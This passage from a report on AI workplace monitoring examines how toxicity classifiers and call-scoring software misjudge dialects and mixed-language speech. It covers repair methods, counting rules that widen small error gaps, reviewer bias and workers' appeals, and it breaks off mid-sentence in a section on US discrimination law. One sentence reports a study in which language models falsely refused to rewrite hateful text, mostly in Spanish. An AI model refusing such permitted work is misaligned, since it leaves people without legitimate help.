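Debiased training made almost no difference. Filtering reduced false flags on African American English, but the classifier then flagged Black authors 1.8 times as often as white authors, up from 1.7. Correcting the labels worked best by both measures, though the ratio was still 1.5. The models are old, but the explanation for these results probably still applies: a method that accepts a wrong label as correct cannot learn that the tweet was harmless.

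Debiased training had a larger effect on swearing. The original classifier flagged 65% of harmless tweets that contained swear words, and training it not to rely on those words reduced this to about 44%. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to about 90%. An employer that forbids harassment but tolerates swearing at a broken scanner might accept the lower accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's conversions in a real product and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators. That costs more, and an employer can't do it for a vendor, but it can ask the vendor who labelled the training data and send examples that the employer's own staff have relabelled.

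A newer method uses a classifier's mistakes to retrain it. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, collect the harmless posts that a classifier wrongly flags. Software finds the word in each post that contributes most to a classifier's decision, replaces it with a random word, and repeats until the decision changes. For example, "This damn scanner died again" might become "This purple scanner died again". The researchers add the altered posts to the training data as harmless examples and retrain. The method uses every false flag, whichever group it comes from, so nobody has to choose which group to help.

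On a small neural network, this method reduced the gap in false-flag rates between the worst-affected groups and the others by 6.3% to 13.7% in relative terms. In the dataset with the best result, the rate fell from 32% to about 29% for the worst-affected groups and from 13% to 12% for the others. Across five models, 48 of 60 runs met the researchers' standard, which required a gap at least 4% smaller, no increase in false flags and little loss of F1. The method worked less well on the largest model, and the researchers did not test it on large generative models. Their main measures did not include the miss rate, so an employer would need to check that separately.

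Their comparison with older methods shows why the size of the gap is a poor target by itself. One method, which deletes and duplicates training examples to balance the groups, reduced the gap on one dataset by 60%, but it raised the false-flag rate for all groups. The rate rose from 21% to 35% for the worst-affected groups and from 10% to 31% for everyone else.

### ToxGate and mixed-language text

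On Hindi–English posts, Detoxify catches English swearing but misses most romanised slurs, while a set of simple rules does the opposite. A system that combined their scores with fixed weights would rely on Detoxify as much for a Hindi insult as for an English one. ToxGate, which Chebolu and colleagues published in July 2026, learns to adjust the weights for each message.

A language model first turns the message into a list of numbers, *h*. ToxGate turns the scores from each of three sources (Detoxify, the Indian-language abuse model and the rules) into further lists, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃. For each source it calculates a gate *g*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, from *h* and that source's scores. It then combines them, multiplying each number in *u* by the matching number in *g*:

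combined = h + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + g₃u₃

A gate near 0 excludes a source, and a gate near 1 includes it. The system learns from labelled posts how to set the gates, and it classifies the message from the combined list.

Chebolu and colleagues added ToxGate to four language models. When they trained and tested the models on the same dataset, ToxGate raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts, in 10 of 12 cases, but never by more than 0.010. The gains were larger when they trained on one Hindi–English dataset and tested on another, with average macro-F1 rising from 0.565 to 0.632 and improvements in seven of eight cases. This second test is closer to an employer's situation, because workers' messages will differ from the vendor's training data.

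More than half of that improvement came from one model in one direction, which gained 0.286. The other seven cases gained about 0.035 on average. ToxGate also raised macro-F1 on explicit slurs from 0.680 to 0.739, but on romanised Hindi it scored 0.768, just below the plain models' 0.770.

The gates show little sign of switching sources on and off. Their averages stayed near the middle of the range, and in the four published examples all were between 0.46 and 0.50. Chebolu and colleagues caution against treating the gate values as explanations of individual decisions. ToxGate is a promising way to improve accuracy on mixed text, but they did not compare false-flag rates between groups of speakers, and no one has shown that it makes errors more equal.

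### A separate threshold for each language

If harmless messages in one language score too high, the employer can raise the threshold for that language. To set the thresholds, a tester scores harmless sentences in each language and chooses the score that only 5% of them exceed. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes machine translation for 1,600 languages, uses a version of this method to measure how much toxicity translation adds. It sets a baseline for each language from professionally written harmless sentences, then chooses thresholds that flag about 5% of harmless translations.

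Every language needs its own sample for checking the system's thresholds. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) chose a threshold from 1,000 examples in US English and found that the promised accuracy did not carry over to other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) adds that a system with thresholds checked only in English gives speakers of less-resourced languages less reliable decisions without warning.

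The sample also has to be large. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on requests to a digital assistant in 51 languages. They set each language's threshold to keep errors at 5%. Even with 500 labelled examples per language, about half of the thresholds led to more errors than that on new requests. If a threshold is set to just meet the limit, errors will exceed it about half the time, so an employer should leave a margin.

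A stricter method accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that it meets the 5% limit. With 300 examples per language, this method found an acceptable threshold in 63% of attempts for one model, 55% for another, and 11% for the third.

Raising a threshold also means missing more abuse. Workers who share a language often use it with each other, so the people who lose protection are often the ones the employer wanted to help. How much they lose depends on the cause of the false flags. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of Group A's harmless messages and misses 20% of its abusive ones. Group B has twice as many false flags, and the employer raises its threshold until the two groups' rates match. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the results are:

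| Cause of Group B's extra false flags | False flags and misses before | False flags and misses after |
|---|---|---|
| All of Group B's messages score too high | 10% and 11% | 5% and 20% |
| The monitor is worse at telling Group B's abusive messages from harmless ones | 10% and 20% | 5% and 32% |

The new threshold gives both groups the same error rates if all of Group B's messages score too high. But if the monitor is worse at telling abuse from harmless talk for Group B, equal false-flag rates leave nearly a third of that group's abusive messages undetected.

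Sabadin and colleagues also warn that raising sensitivity to catch more abuse in a language the system understands poorly will flag more of its speakers' ordinary messages. The guard models they tested performed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so no threshold could have made them useful in either.

Language-specific thresholds don't suit code-switched messages, which have no single language. They don't suit dialects either, because the software would have to guess which workers speak one, and employment law may restrict a threshold that depends on such a guess.

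### Translating before scoring

An employer can translate every message into English and score the translation instead of adjusting thresholds. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), this method beat off-the-shelf classifiers in 12 of 16 languages when one classifier scored all the translations. The advantage appeared mainly where no classifier trained for that language and type of text was available.

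Yao and colleagues' test shows how translation can make a single confidence threshold fairer. The models acted on a request without human help if they were at least 90% confident and otherwise passed it to a person. One model correctly understood "hey siri saa ngapi", Swahili for "hey Siri, what's the time", but was only 52% confident, compared with 98% for the English version. Among requests that a model understood in both languages, it acted on the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often. After machine translation into English, the difference was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

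Much of the inequality returned when Yao and colleagues held every language to the same 5% error rate. English then led the average of the other languages by 6.7 to 13.7 points with translation, compared with 17.3 to 18.9 without it. Errors also rose in some languages. With one model, translation increased the share of Swahili requests handled automatically from 36% to 58%, but the error rate among those requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

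It is easier to tell from a translation what someone wants from an assistant than whether a remark is an insult. In Spain, "¡No me jodas, ya has acabado!" is a friendly way to say "No way, you've finished already!", but a literal translation begins "Don't fuck with me". A translator that softens rude language can also hide real abuse. The employer should therefore run its test sentences through both the translator and the classifier, and keep the original message for the reviewer. Translation also doesn't help with AAE, which is already English, and it may send workers' private messages to another company's servers.

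### Sending uncertain messages to a reviewer

An automated system can leave uncertain cases to a person. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues compared two rules for doing this, using paired English and mixed-language posts. The low-confidence rule sends a post to a reviewer unless the detector labels it hateful or harmless with at least 96.5% confidence. Under the disagreement rule, the detector scores an English and a mixed-language version of the same post, and the post goes to a reviewer if the outcomes differ.

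| Rule | Language form | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | English | 6.9% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Original thresholds | Tamil–English mix | 10.4% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Low confidence | English | 3.1% | 4.1% | 19.7% |
| Low confidence | Tamil–English mix | 3.2% | 1.6% | 41.7% |
| Disagreement | Tamil–English mix | 4.6% | 0.3% | 35.5% |

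The low-confidence rule cut the gap in false flags between English and mixed posts from 3.5 percentage points to 0.1, but the gap in review rates grew from about 16 points to 22. An auditor who looked only at false flags would miss that people who mix languages now have far more of their messages read.

The disagreement rule needed fewer reviews and allowed less hate, but the researchers already had an English version of every post. An employer would have to translate each post, and the researchers did not measure the cost of translation or the errors it would add.

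Extra review burdens workers even when the reviewer clears every message. A manager or compliance officer reads a worker's jokes, complaints and private plans because of the language she wrote them in. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly find violations in the same share of the harmless messages they read from each group, a group whose harmless messages they read twice as often will get twice as many wrongful findings. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues themselves warn that more deferral may concentrate scrutiny and delay on communities that mix languages.

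Deferring to a human reviewer also helps only if the system would otherwise have acted alone. If a monitor already sends every match to a reviewer, deferral only adds more messages to the queue. It would be more useful for steps that take effect before any review, such as Microsoft's insider-risk link.

### Monitoring less

An employer can avoid some unequal errors by not scanning for things it doesn't need to find. If its policy forbids only harassment, it can switch off the profanity classifier and the list of swear words. Workers who swear more would then get fewer false flags, provided the harassment classifier does not also react to swearing. The employer could also leave informal team chats out of the scan, or search messages only after a complaint. Each choice reduces the number of harmless messages that strangers read, but some abuse will go undetected unless someone reports it.

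Researchers have studied narrowing the scan much less than retraining. The main support for it is the principle of data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) apply that principle to toxicity detection systems in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*.

The employer can also decide not to use the monitor for a particular language. In Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues' test, the detector sent 64% of posts written entirely in Tamil to review, and 79% under the low-confidence rule. At those rates, a monitor does little more than forward messages to a reviewer, who would need to read Tamil. If a monitor can't distinguish abuse from harmless talk in a language and no reviewer reads that language, the employer has no basis for acting against anyone on its flags.

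Speakers of that language then lose automatic protection, though a monitor that performs close to chance gave them little. A bully could also deliberately switch to the unmonitored language. The employer therefore needs to give those workers another way to get help, such as a complaints contact who speaks the language. The employer should also send test messages to confirm that the monitor is really off, because classifiers for other languages may still run on the same text.

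### Judging a message in its context

A person who overhears "I'm going to kill you" in a break room usually knows whether it is a joke, because she knows who said it and what happened before. Berezin and colleagues argue that toxicity detectors should be judged by the same standard. They define toxicity as a property of an event, in which a particular audience receives a message in a particular setting. Its size depends on how far the audience thinks the message breaks the relevant norms, *v*, and how much stress it causes them, *s*, both from 0 to 1. They leave the exact formula open but require the result to be zero if either is zero. One option is:

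toxicity = v × s

If a warehouse team considers it normal to swear at equipment, *v* is close to zero, and so is the toxicity of the complaint about the scanner. A polite remark that humiliates a colleague contains no offensive word but could score 0.8 on both factors, giving a toxicity of 0.64. The definition therefore addresses both over-flagged dialect and missed abuse. Berezin and colleagues also propose testing whether such a system changes its answer when the same words appear in a different relationship, and whether it expresses uncertainty or defers to a person when it lacks the context.

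Berezin and colleagues offer a framework rather than a working detector, and the information it needs raises a serious objection. Estimating stress could involve workers' replies, tone or even heart rate. The system might need to know the sender's race to judge a reclaimed slur. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could be used to justify intrusive surveillance and advise against inferring protected traits or psychological states unless this is necessary and justified.

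The definition also works badly in unequal workplaces. A cleaner who depends on her supervisor for shifts may answer his insults with "ok, no problem". A system that looked for signs of stress in her replies would find none. Berezin and colleagues say that missing evidence of stress should not count as evidence that a person is not stressed, but software would still have to recognise that the evidence was missing.

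A more limited approach is to look at context only after a message is flagged. The monitor would scan single messages as before, and a second model or a reviewer would see a few messages surrounding each flagged one. This could remove many false flags while exposing less of workers' private conversations. It would miss abuse that doesn't trigger the initial flag.

### Suggesting a rewrite in private

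A monitor could also show the sender a politer version of a message before she sends it, without telling anyone else. If the suggestion was based on a misreading of her dialect, she could reject it in a few seconds, and the false flag would not go on her record. Other suggestions might stop her from sending a colleague a remark she would regret.

Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying Toxic Communication*, built a prototype for workplace chat in which one model detects toxic messages and another rewrites them. The rewrites averaged 0.930 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, but a separate classifier judged only 71.2% of them non-toxic. The researchers planned to connect the tool to Slack and Teams but have not yet done so, and no organisation has tried it.

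The similarity score does not always reflect important changes in meaning. In one example, "If you can't meet deadlines, maybe this project is too much for you" becomes an offer to discuss changing the project's scope or providing more support. The original criticises a colleague and offers no help, so a manager who accepted the suggestion without thinking would have made a promise that wasn't in the original message.

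The tool could also reproduce the bias it is meant to reduce. Its detector was trained on the 2017 tweet dataset in which annotators labelled most AAE tweets offensive. An AAE speaker might therefore see far more suggestions than her colleagues, each implying that she should write differently. Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues report weaker performance on multilingual and informal text, and their published code is designed for messages in a single language, so it is poorly suited to code-switching.

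Other rewriting models also work less well in some languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse to clean up hateful text because they mistake the request for a harmful one. These refusals were especially common in Spanish, where swear words seem to trigger many of them.

Private suggestions do little for the target of deliberate abuse. A supervisor who means to threaten someone can ignore the suggestion, or accept it and send a threat that is harder to prove. Suggestions make more sense for swearing and rudeness than for threats and harassment, which workers still need a way to report to someone who can act. If the employer logs rejected suggestions, the tool is no longer private and becomes another way to monitor workers.

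### Choosing a repair

The same error pattern can have several causes, so the employer should choose a fix based on its test results and then repeat the tests for every group. It should compare false flags, misses and review rates, because a fix can improve one of them by making another worse.

| What the tests show | Repair to try | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags a dialect's grammar or vocabulary | Ask the vendor for training data labelled by speakers of the dialect | Slow, and reduces the gap without closing it |
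| One group gets more flags because it swears more, and the policy forbids only harassment | Stop monitoring profanity | The harassment classifier may still react to swearing |
| The monitor separates abuse from harmless talk well in a language, but all scores are too high or too low | Set a threshold for that language | Needs hundreds of labelled messages, and a higher threshold misses more abuse |
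| The monitor works well in English but poorly in another language | Translate before scoring | Translation can add or remove abuse |
| The monitor misses slurs from one language in mixed messages | Add the slurs and their spellings to the word list, or combine several detectors as ToxGate does | Lists go out of date and ignore context |
| An automatic system makes errors mainly on messages it is unsure about | Send those messages to a reviewer who knows the language | More of some groups' messages get read |
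| Jokes and quoted abuse cause many false flags | Check the surrounding messages after a flag | Exposes more conversation and does not find missed abuse |
| Most flags concern mild rudeness | Offer private rewriting suggestions | Does not stop deliberate abuse, and may keep correcting dialect |
| Transcription adds swear words that nobody said | Use better transcription and listen to the recording before acting | Takes reviewers' time |
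| The monitor cannot separate abuse from harmless talk in a language, and no other repair works | Do not use it for that language | Workers need another way to report abuse |

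## From a flag to discipline

No fix removes every false flag, so what a worker loses depends on what her employer does with the flags that remain. Systems that monitor chat and email, such as Microsoft's, normally send flagged messages to an investigator, who can dismiss the flag, warn the sender or open a case. Call-scoring software often skips this review and gives the agent's manager a score for each call, which the manager may use for coaching, pay or discipline. A worker can then lose money without anyone deciding whether a particular sentence broke a rule.

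### What employers, workers and vendors report

Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, uses an OpenAI system to analyse its staff's calls. According to a whistleblower's account in the Guardian, summarised by Rose (2026) in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, awards a percentage score, and gives managers pass or fail results that they use to analyse performance. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that the monitoring covers dozens of staff and that the company also uses the data to look for ways to sell more.

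The company describes the system as a support tool that does not make decisions, and says it has received no formal complaints or grievances about it. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness, because the monitoring had been running for only a couple of months, and an agent who doesn't know how the software treats her accent has nothing specific to complain about. However, the whistleblower's account does not describe anyone losing pay or a job over a score.

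Burger King is testing a headset assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Durbin's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026) reports that Patty can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. The company says Patty is meant for coaching and does not score individuals. But Human Resources Director's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports that managers can ask how their restaurant is scoring on friendliness, and that the company is working on ways to capture tone of voice. If the software counts only English phrases, a worker who says "bienvenidos" and "gracias" to Spanish-speaking customers will make her restaurant look less friendly.

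The clearest evidence that scores affect pay comes from British call centres. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with sentiment analysis, which is software that rates how positive or negative a conversation is. The representatives said that these ratings could change variable pay by up to 40%.

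Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Many representatives suspected that it was sensitive to accents. Developers and managers typically replied that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Neither side had published test results, so the accent penalty remains a suspicion, but a reasonable one because researchers have measured unequal transcription errors.

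The best-described route from a score to dismissal involves driving rather than language. For *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move*, Waite (2026) interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in Texas. An app scores each trip from 0 to 100 for speed, braking, cornering and acceleration, and the store displays the results on a leaderboard. Kearney says managers write up drivers who score below 85 and eventually lock them out of the company's system. This is one worker's account of one store, and neither Domino's nor the app's maker responded to Waite. The account shows how an employer can attach discipline to a cut-off, which would work the same way for a score based on speech.

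A measure can also disadvantage multilingual work without analysing any words. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, who often used interpreters to talk to patients with limited English. Her employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long. The article doesn't establish that interpreting caused the delay, but interpreted conversations usually take longer because the interpreter has to repeat most of what people say. An employer that scores bilingual agents on call length should compare them with others who handle the same kind of call.

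Vendors' documents describe more than reporters have confirmed. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, a study for the research group Cracked Labs, Christl (2023) examined thousands of pages of documentation for Genesys call-centre software. The software can search transcripts for phrases an employer considers inappropriate, such as "calm down" or "I just work here". It can also score words, positively for "perfect" and "great" and negatively for "ridiculous" and "unfair". In one sample report, the customer's words scored −30 and the agent's +27, for a total of −3. An employer that judged agents by the total would hold this one responsible for the customer's anger. An agent could also lose points for sympathising with a customer, for example by saying "I agree, that fee is ridiculous, I'll refund it".

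Christl found signs that many of these functions are in use in Europe but concluded that it remains unclear how employers deploy them. Newer products for email and chat call for similar caution. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, reports that Smarsh and Global Relay market AI tools that they say can find misconduct hidden in everyday messages. The vendors' promise to weigh tone and context does not show that the software does so equally well in Tagalog and English.

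### No published audit by dialect or language

None of these accounts compares outcomes for workers who speak different languages or dialects. A limited search of research papers found no published audit of a deployed workplace monitor that does, though employers and vendors may have run such audits privately, and one may exist outside the research literature. Without such an audit, nobody can say from public evidence how much more often a monitor leads to warnings, lost pay or dismissal for speakers of African American English, for example. The false-flag rates researchers measured on tweets do not estimate those outcomes.

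*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), the closest work, sets out how to test whether a chatbot serves speakers of some dialects worse than others. Its researchers, who have audited algorithms both as outsiders and as consultants to companies, designed it with the barriers to outside auditors in mind. Those barriers are probably higher for a workplace monitor. Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, but an auditor needs the employer's permission to run messages through its monitoring policy, and the employer's cooperation to see what happened to the people the policy flagged.

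Cunningham and colleagues' procedure for auditing speech systems would suit a call centre. The auditors first define the setting, the language varieties and the risk. They then build a test set that includes ordinary requests, job vocabulary, code-switching and indirect requests, and report how many speakers, utterances and minutes of audio it contains, along with the devices and recording conditions. The panel needs fluent speakers of each variety, someone to calculate the error rates and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the field. It records transcription errors separately from changes of meaning and changes of tone.

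A monitor could have nearly equal error rates across language varieties and still lead to very unequal discipline. A workplace audit would therefore also have to report, for each variety, how many harmless messages or calls the monitor flagged, how many of those flags reviewers upheld, and how many led to a warning or a loss of pay.

### How counting rules enlarge small gaps

A monthly count of flags can enlarge a small gap in error rates, just as Microsoft's limit of five flagged messages a day can. Suppose two workers each send 1,000 harmless messages a month. The monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of worker A's messages and 0.3% of worker B's, so A averages two false flags and B three. Five flags in a month trigger a warning, and nobody removes false flags from the count.

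The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when rare events happen independently at a constant average rate. With an average of λ flags a month, the chance of at least five is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

The result is 5.3% for A (λ = 2) and 18.5% for B (λ = 3). The monitor errs 1.5 times as often on B's messages, but B is 3.5 times as likely to get a warning. The ratio depends on how many flags the employer requires:

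| Flags that trigger a warning | Worker A | Worker B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 32.3% | 57.7% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 18.5% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 1.19% | 10.9 |

Requiring more flags protects both workers, but a larger share of the remaining wrongful warnings goes to B. The ratio looks worst in the last row, where the difference in actual risk is only about one percentage point. An employer that reports only the ratio or only the difference can therefore mislead.

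Further rules widen the gap again. Suppose the count restarts each month and a worker who gets warnings in three different months in a year loses her job. Although neither worker has written anything abusive, worker A's chance of dismissal that year is about 2.2%, and worker B's is 38.7%.

The calculation assumes that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. Real flags often come in bursts, for example when a team repeats a joke all afternoon. If false flags always came in groups of five, A would average 0.4 bursts a month and B 0.6. Their chances of a warning would rise to 33% and 45%, but the ratio between them would fall to 1.4. Clustering can therefore make a counting rule much harsher for everyone while making it look less unequal.

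Workers within a group also differ. If half of a group averages one false flag a month and half averages five, perhaps because only some of them use a word that the monitor wrongly flags, the group's average is still three, but about 28% of its members would get a warning in a given month instead of 18.5%. Nearly all of those warned would be people who use the word. To reduce these effects, an employer can count incidents instead of messages, so that ten versions of one joke count once. It should also adjust for how many messages each worker sends, because a dispatcher who sends 1,500 messages a month at worker A's error rate averages three false flags, the same as worker B.

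Cut-offs for average scores have a similar effect. Suppose an agent's monthly call score averages 88, with a standard deviation of two points, and her manager writes her up if it falls below 85. She then has a 6.7% chance of being written up in any given month. If transcription errors caused by her accent lower her average by one point, that chance rises to 15.9%.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

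A competent reviewer could prevent most of this. If reviewers dismissed 80% of both workers' false flags, A would average 0.4 upheld flags a month and B 0.6, and each would have less than a 0.05% chance of reaching the five that trigger a warning. But a reviewer who doesn't know B's dialect could add far more inequality than the monitor does. If the reviewer dismissed only 40% of B's false flags but still 80% of A's, B would average 1.8 upheld flags a month, and her chance of a warning would be about 1 in 27, compared with 1 in 16,000 for A.

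Evidence on how reviewers treat biased advice comes mostly from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants with simulated AI recommendations. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview (Human Resources Director, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The first round had no AI advice, and the others had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice.

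University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice favoured one racial group, they followed it up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The researchers limited participants' time because real screeners spend about a minute on each résumé.

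Reviewers of flagged messages might not uphold 90% of false flags, because the study's candidates were equally qualified and participants could follow the advice without choosing anyone worse. A reviewer who reads "the fucking scanner died again" has evidence that it isn't harassment. But if she can't understand the message, she has little basis for overruling the flag, and her position is closer to that of the participants.

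In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

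Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the biased model as the fair one. They did so in 55% of cases, according to an abstract of the same study by Gaudeul and colleagues. Someone who ignored the advice altogether might agree with it about half the time, so this was not blind obedience. But human oversight did not prevent the biased model's discrimination.

The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could override the model's advice. So even if an employer replaces a biased monitor, its reviewers can still discipline workers unequally. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

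Labelling text is closer to reviewing messages. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label themes such as vaccine hesitancy in quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model. They strongly tended to adopt the suggestions and were generally more confident in their work than those who saw none. They were no faster, and with GPT-4's suggestions they averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds without, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Time spent on a flag therefore doesn't show that a reviewer judged it independently.

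When Schroeder and colleagues used these influenced labels to grade the model, its measured performance rose significantly. An employer that calculates a monitor's precision from its reviewers' decisions could overestimate it for the same reason. The second review suggested for dialect flags can reveal this error in any language, especially if the new reviewers also see unflagged messages and don't know which messages were flagged.

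By contrast, *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) concluded that hints from a model had a negligible influence on annotators labelling hate speech in material that combines media such as text and images. Agreement between annotators, out of a possible 1, was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 on a new set of 500 items without them. If the hints had pulled everyone towards the same answer, the difference should have been larger. But the study did not measure how often annotators gave the model's suggested answer, so it is weaker evidence than Schroeder and colleagues' direct comparison.

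Reviewers in these experiments did not see flagged messages in AAE, in a language they could not read, or in a mixture of languages. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that guidance on dialect can reduce mistakes, but the annotators in it were not reviewing a machine's verdicts.

Reviewers also need context and authority. Christopher To, a management researcher whom Dunham interviewed, points out that harsh language may come from a manager setting a legitimate limit or joking with someone who trusts her. To recommends using the software's output to decide what to look at first, and having people review it before anyone treats it as true. The Waite interview shows what can happen when a reviewer lacks authority. Kearney's job includes writing up other drivers, and the write-ups continue although Kearney knows that the app penalises drivers even for braking suddenly to avoid a crash.

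### Changing how people speak, and abuse that nobody finds

Monitoring can affect workers who never receive a warning. If an agent believes that her accent or dialect lowers her score, the safest response is to change how she speaks. Christl notes that Genesys's software may not recognise some regional dialects reliably, and infers that employers could encourage agents to avoid them, but the study documents no case of this. The Co-op employee who complained of being monitored on "absolutely every word" was describing distrust rather than a change of language.

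There is little direct evidence that monitoring makes workers give up their language or dialect, but it would do serious harm if it did. Two warehouse workers may explain a jammed conveyor to each other faster and more accurately in Spanish than in English. A nurse who stops joking with colleagues in Tagalog loses part of what makes a night shift bearable. Workers can also move their conversations to their own phones, where the employer's policy no longer protects anyone.

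Self-censorship would also distort an audit. Suppose AAE speakers have twice the false-flag rate of their colleagues and respond by writing to everyone in standard English. Their rate would fall to match their colleagues', and the monitor would look fair in the employer's records. Testing the monitor on sentences written in AAE would still reveal the problem. Auditors could also survey workers anonymously about whether they avoid a language or expression because of the monitor, and compare answers from before and after its introduction.

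Counting rules can enlarge gaps in protection for people who suffer abuse, too. Suppose a supervisor sends an employee ten abusive messages in a month, the monitor alerts an investigator after five flags, and its errors are independent. If the monitor misses 20% of abusive messages, the chance of an alert is over 99%. If it misses 77%, as the larger Qwen3Guard model did with implicit hate in romanised Hindi in Sabadin and colleagues' test, the chance is about 6%. The five-flag rule protects senders from occasional errors, but in the second case it leaves the employee almost unprotected.

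According to one paper, software has a real advantage in being able to follow a manager's messages across years and several subordinates, including exchanges that nobody else sees. But the software has to understand the language of the messages, and it misses anything said in person outside a recorded meeting. An employer should therefore never treat a clean monitoring record as evidence against someone who complains. If a cleaner reports that her supervisor insults her in Arabic, an investigator who replies that the system found nothing is using the monitor's failure to discredit her.

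### What a worker needs to contest a flag

A worker can't challenge a flag that she doesn't know about. The employer should tell her in advance what the monitor scans, which languages it covers and what a flag can lead to. It should also tell her about any flag or score that counts against her before it affects her pay or record. According to Pannini and Benassi, unclear scoring criteria leave call-centre workers unsure why they lost points and how to avoid losing them again.

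The evidence she needs depends on what went wrong:

| The worker's objection | Evidence she needs | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't say that word" | The recording, with the time of the flagged word | Someone who knows her accent and listens before reading the transcript |
| "It doesn't mean that in my language" | The original message, the flagged words and any translation the reviewer used | A fluent speaker of that language or dialect |
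| "I was joking", or "I was quoting what he said to me" | The surrounding conversation | Someone who knows the team and can speak to the recipient |
| "The policy doesn't forbid this" | The exact rule and the category that the monitor assigned | Someone responsible for the policy |
| "You counted flags that were dismissed" | Every flag in the total and what reviewers decided about each | Someone who can correct the record |
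| "The monitor misreads people who speak like me" | False-flag rates for her language or dialect, and the size of the test | An independent auditor |

An agent who asks for "the sheet de los turnos" may receive a warning for swearing if the transcript reads "shit." She then needs someone to play the recording, because a second reviewer who only reads the transcript will see the same wrong word. If her employer deletes recordings but keeps transcripts, she may have no way to prove what she said. The employer should therefore keep the audio for as long as it can use the transcript against her.

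Someone other than the first reviewer should hear appeals, and should ideally judge the message before seeing how the monitor classified it. That person needs the power to withdraw a warning, recalculate a score and restore lost pay. A successful appeal should also remove the flag from any running total, because otherwise the flag will still bring the worker closer to her next warning.

Pannini and Benassi found that agents in some call centres can ask a manager to check a call with a negative score, but that in others such a check is hard to get. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the software produced its scores. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. This suggests that workers value a real chance to object, though it doesn't show that the corrected scores were accurate.

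An individual appeal can fix one mistake without revealing a pattern. An agent who wins her appeal over "sheet" may never learn that ten other Spanish speakers received the same warning. The employer should therefore record successful appeals by language and type of error, and share the totals with a union or staff representatives, without names or message texts. Representatives can also ask for test results before the employer buys a system. In many of the workplaces that Pannini and Benassi studied, management consulted representatives only after it had decided to adopt the software.

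## Testing the monitor against employment law

American law does not forbid employers from using inaccurate monitors. A worker who loses pay over a false flag has a discrimination claim only if she can connect the loss to a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It does not list language or dialect, so much of the legal argument is about whether they are proxies for a trait it does list.

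### A US claim, step by step

The simplest claim is intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. A manager who gives warnings for swearing in Spanish but ignores the same swearing in English may be treating workers differently because of national origin. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a worker needs to show only "some harm" to a term or condition of employment. A lost bonus should be enough, but a warning without consequences might not be. Intent is harder to show, because an employer that keeps using a monitor it knows makes more mistakes about one group has not necessarily chosen it because of those mistakes.

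Most claims about a monitor would therefore rely on disparate impact, in which a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group. Congress wrote the steps into Title VII in 1991:

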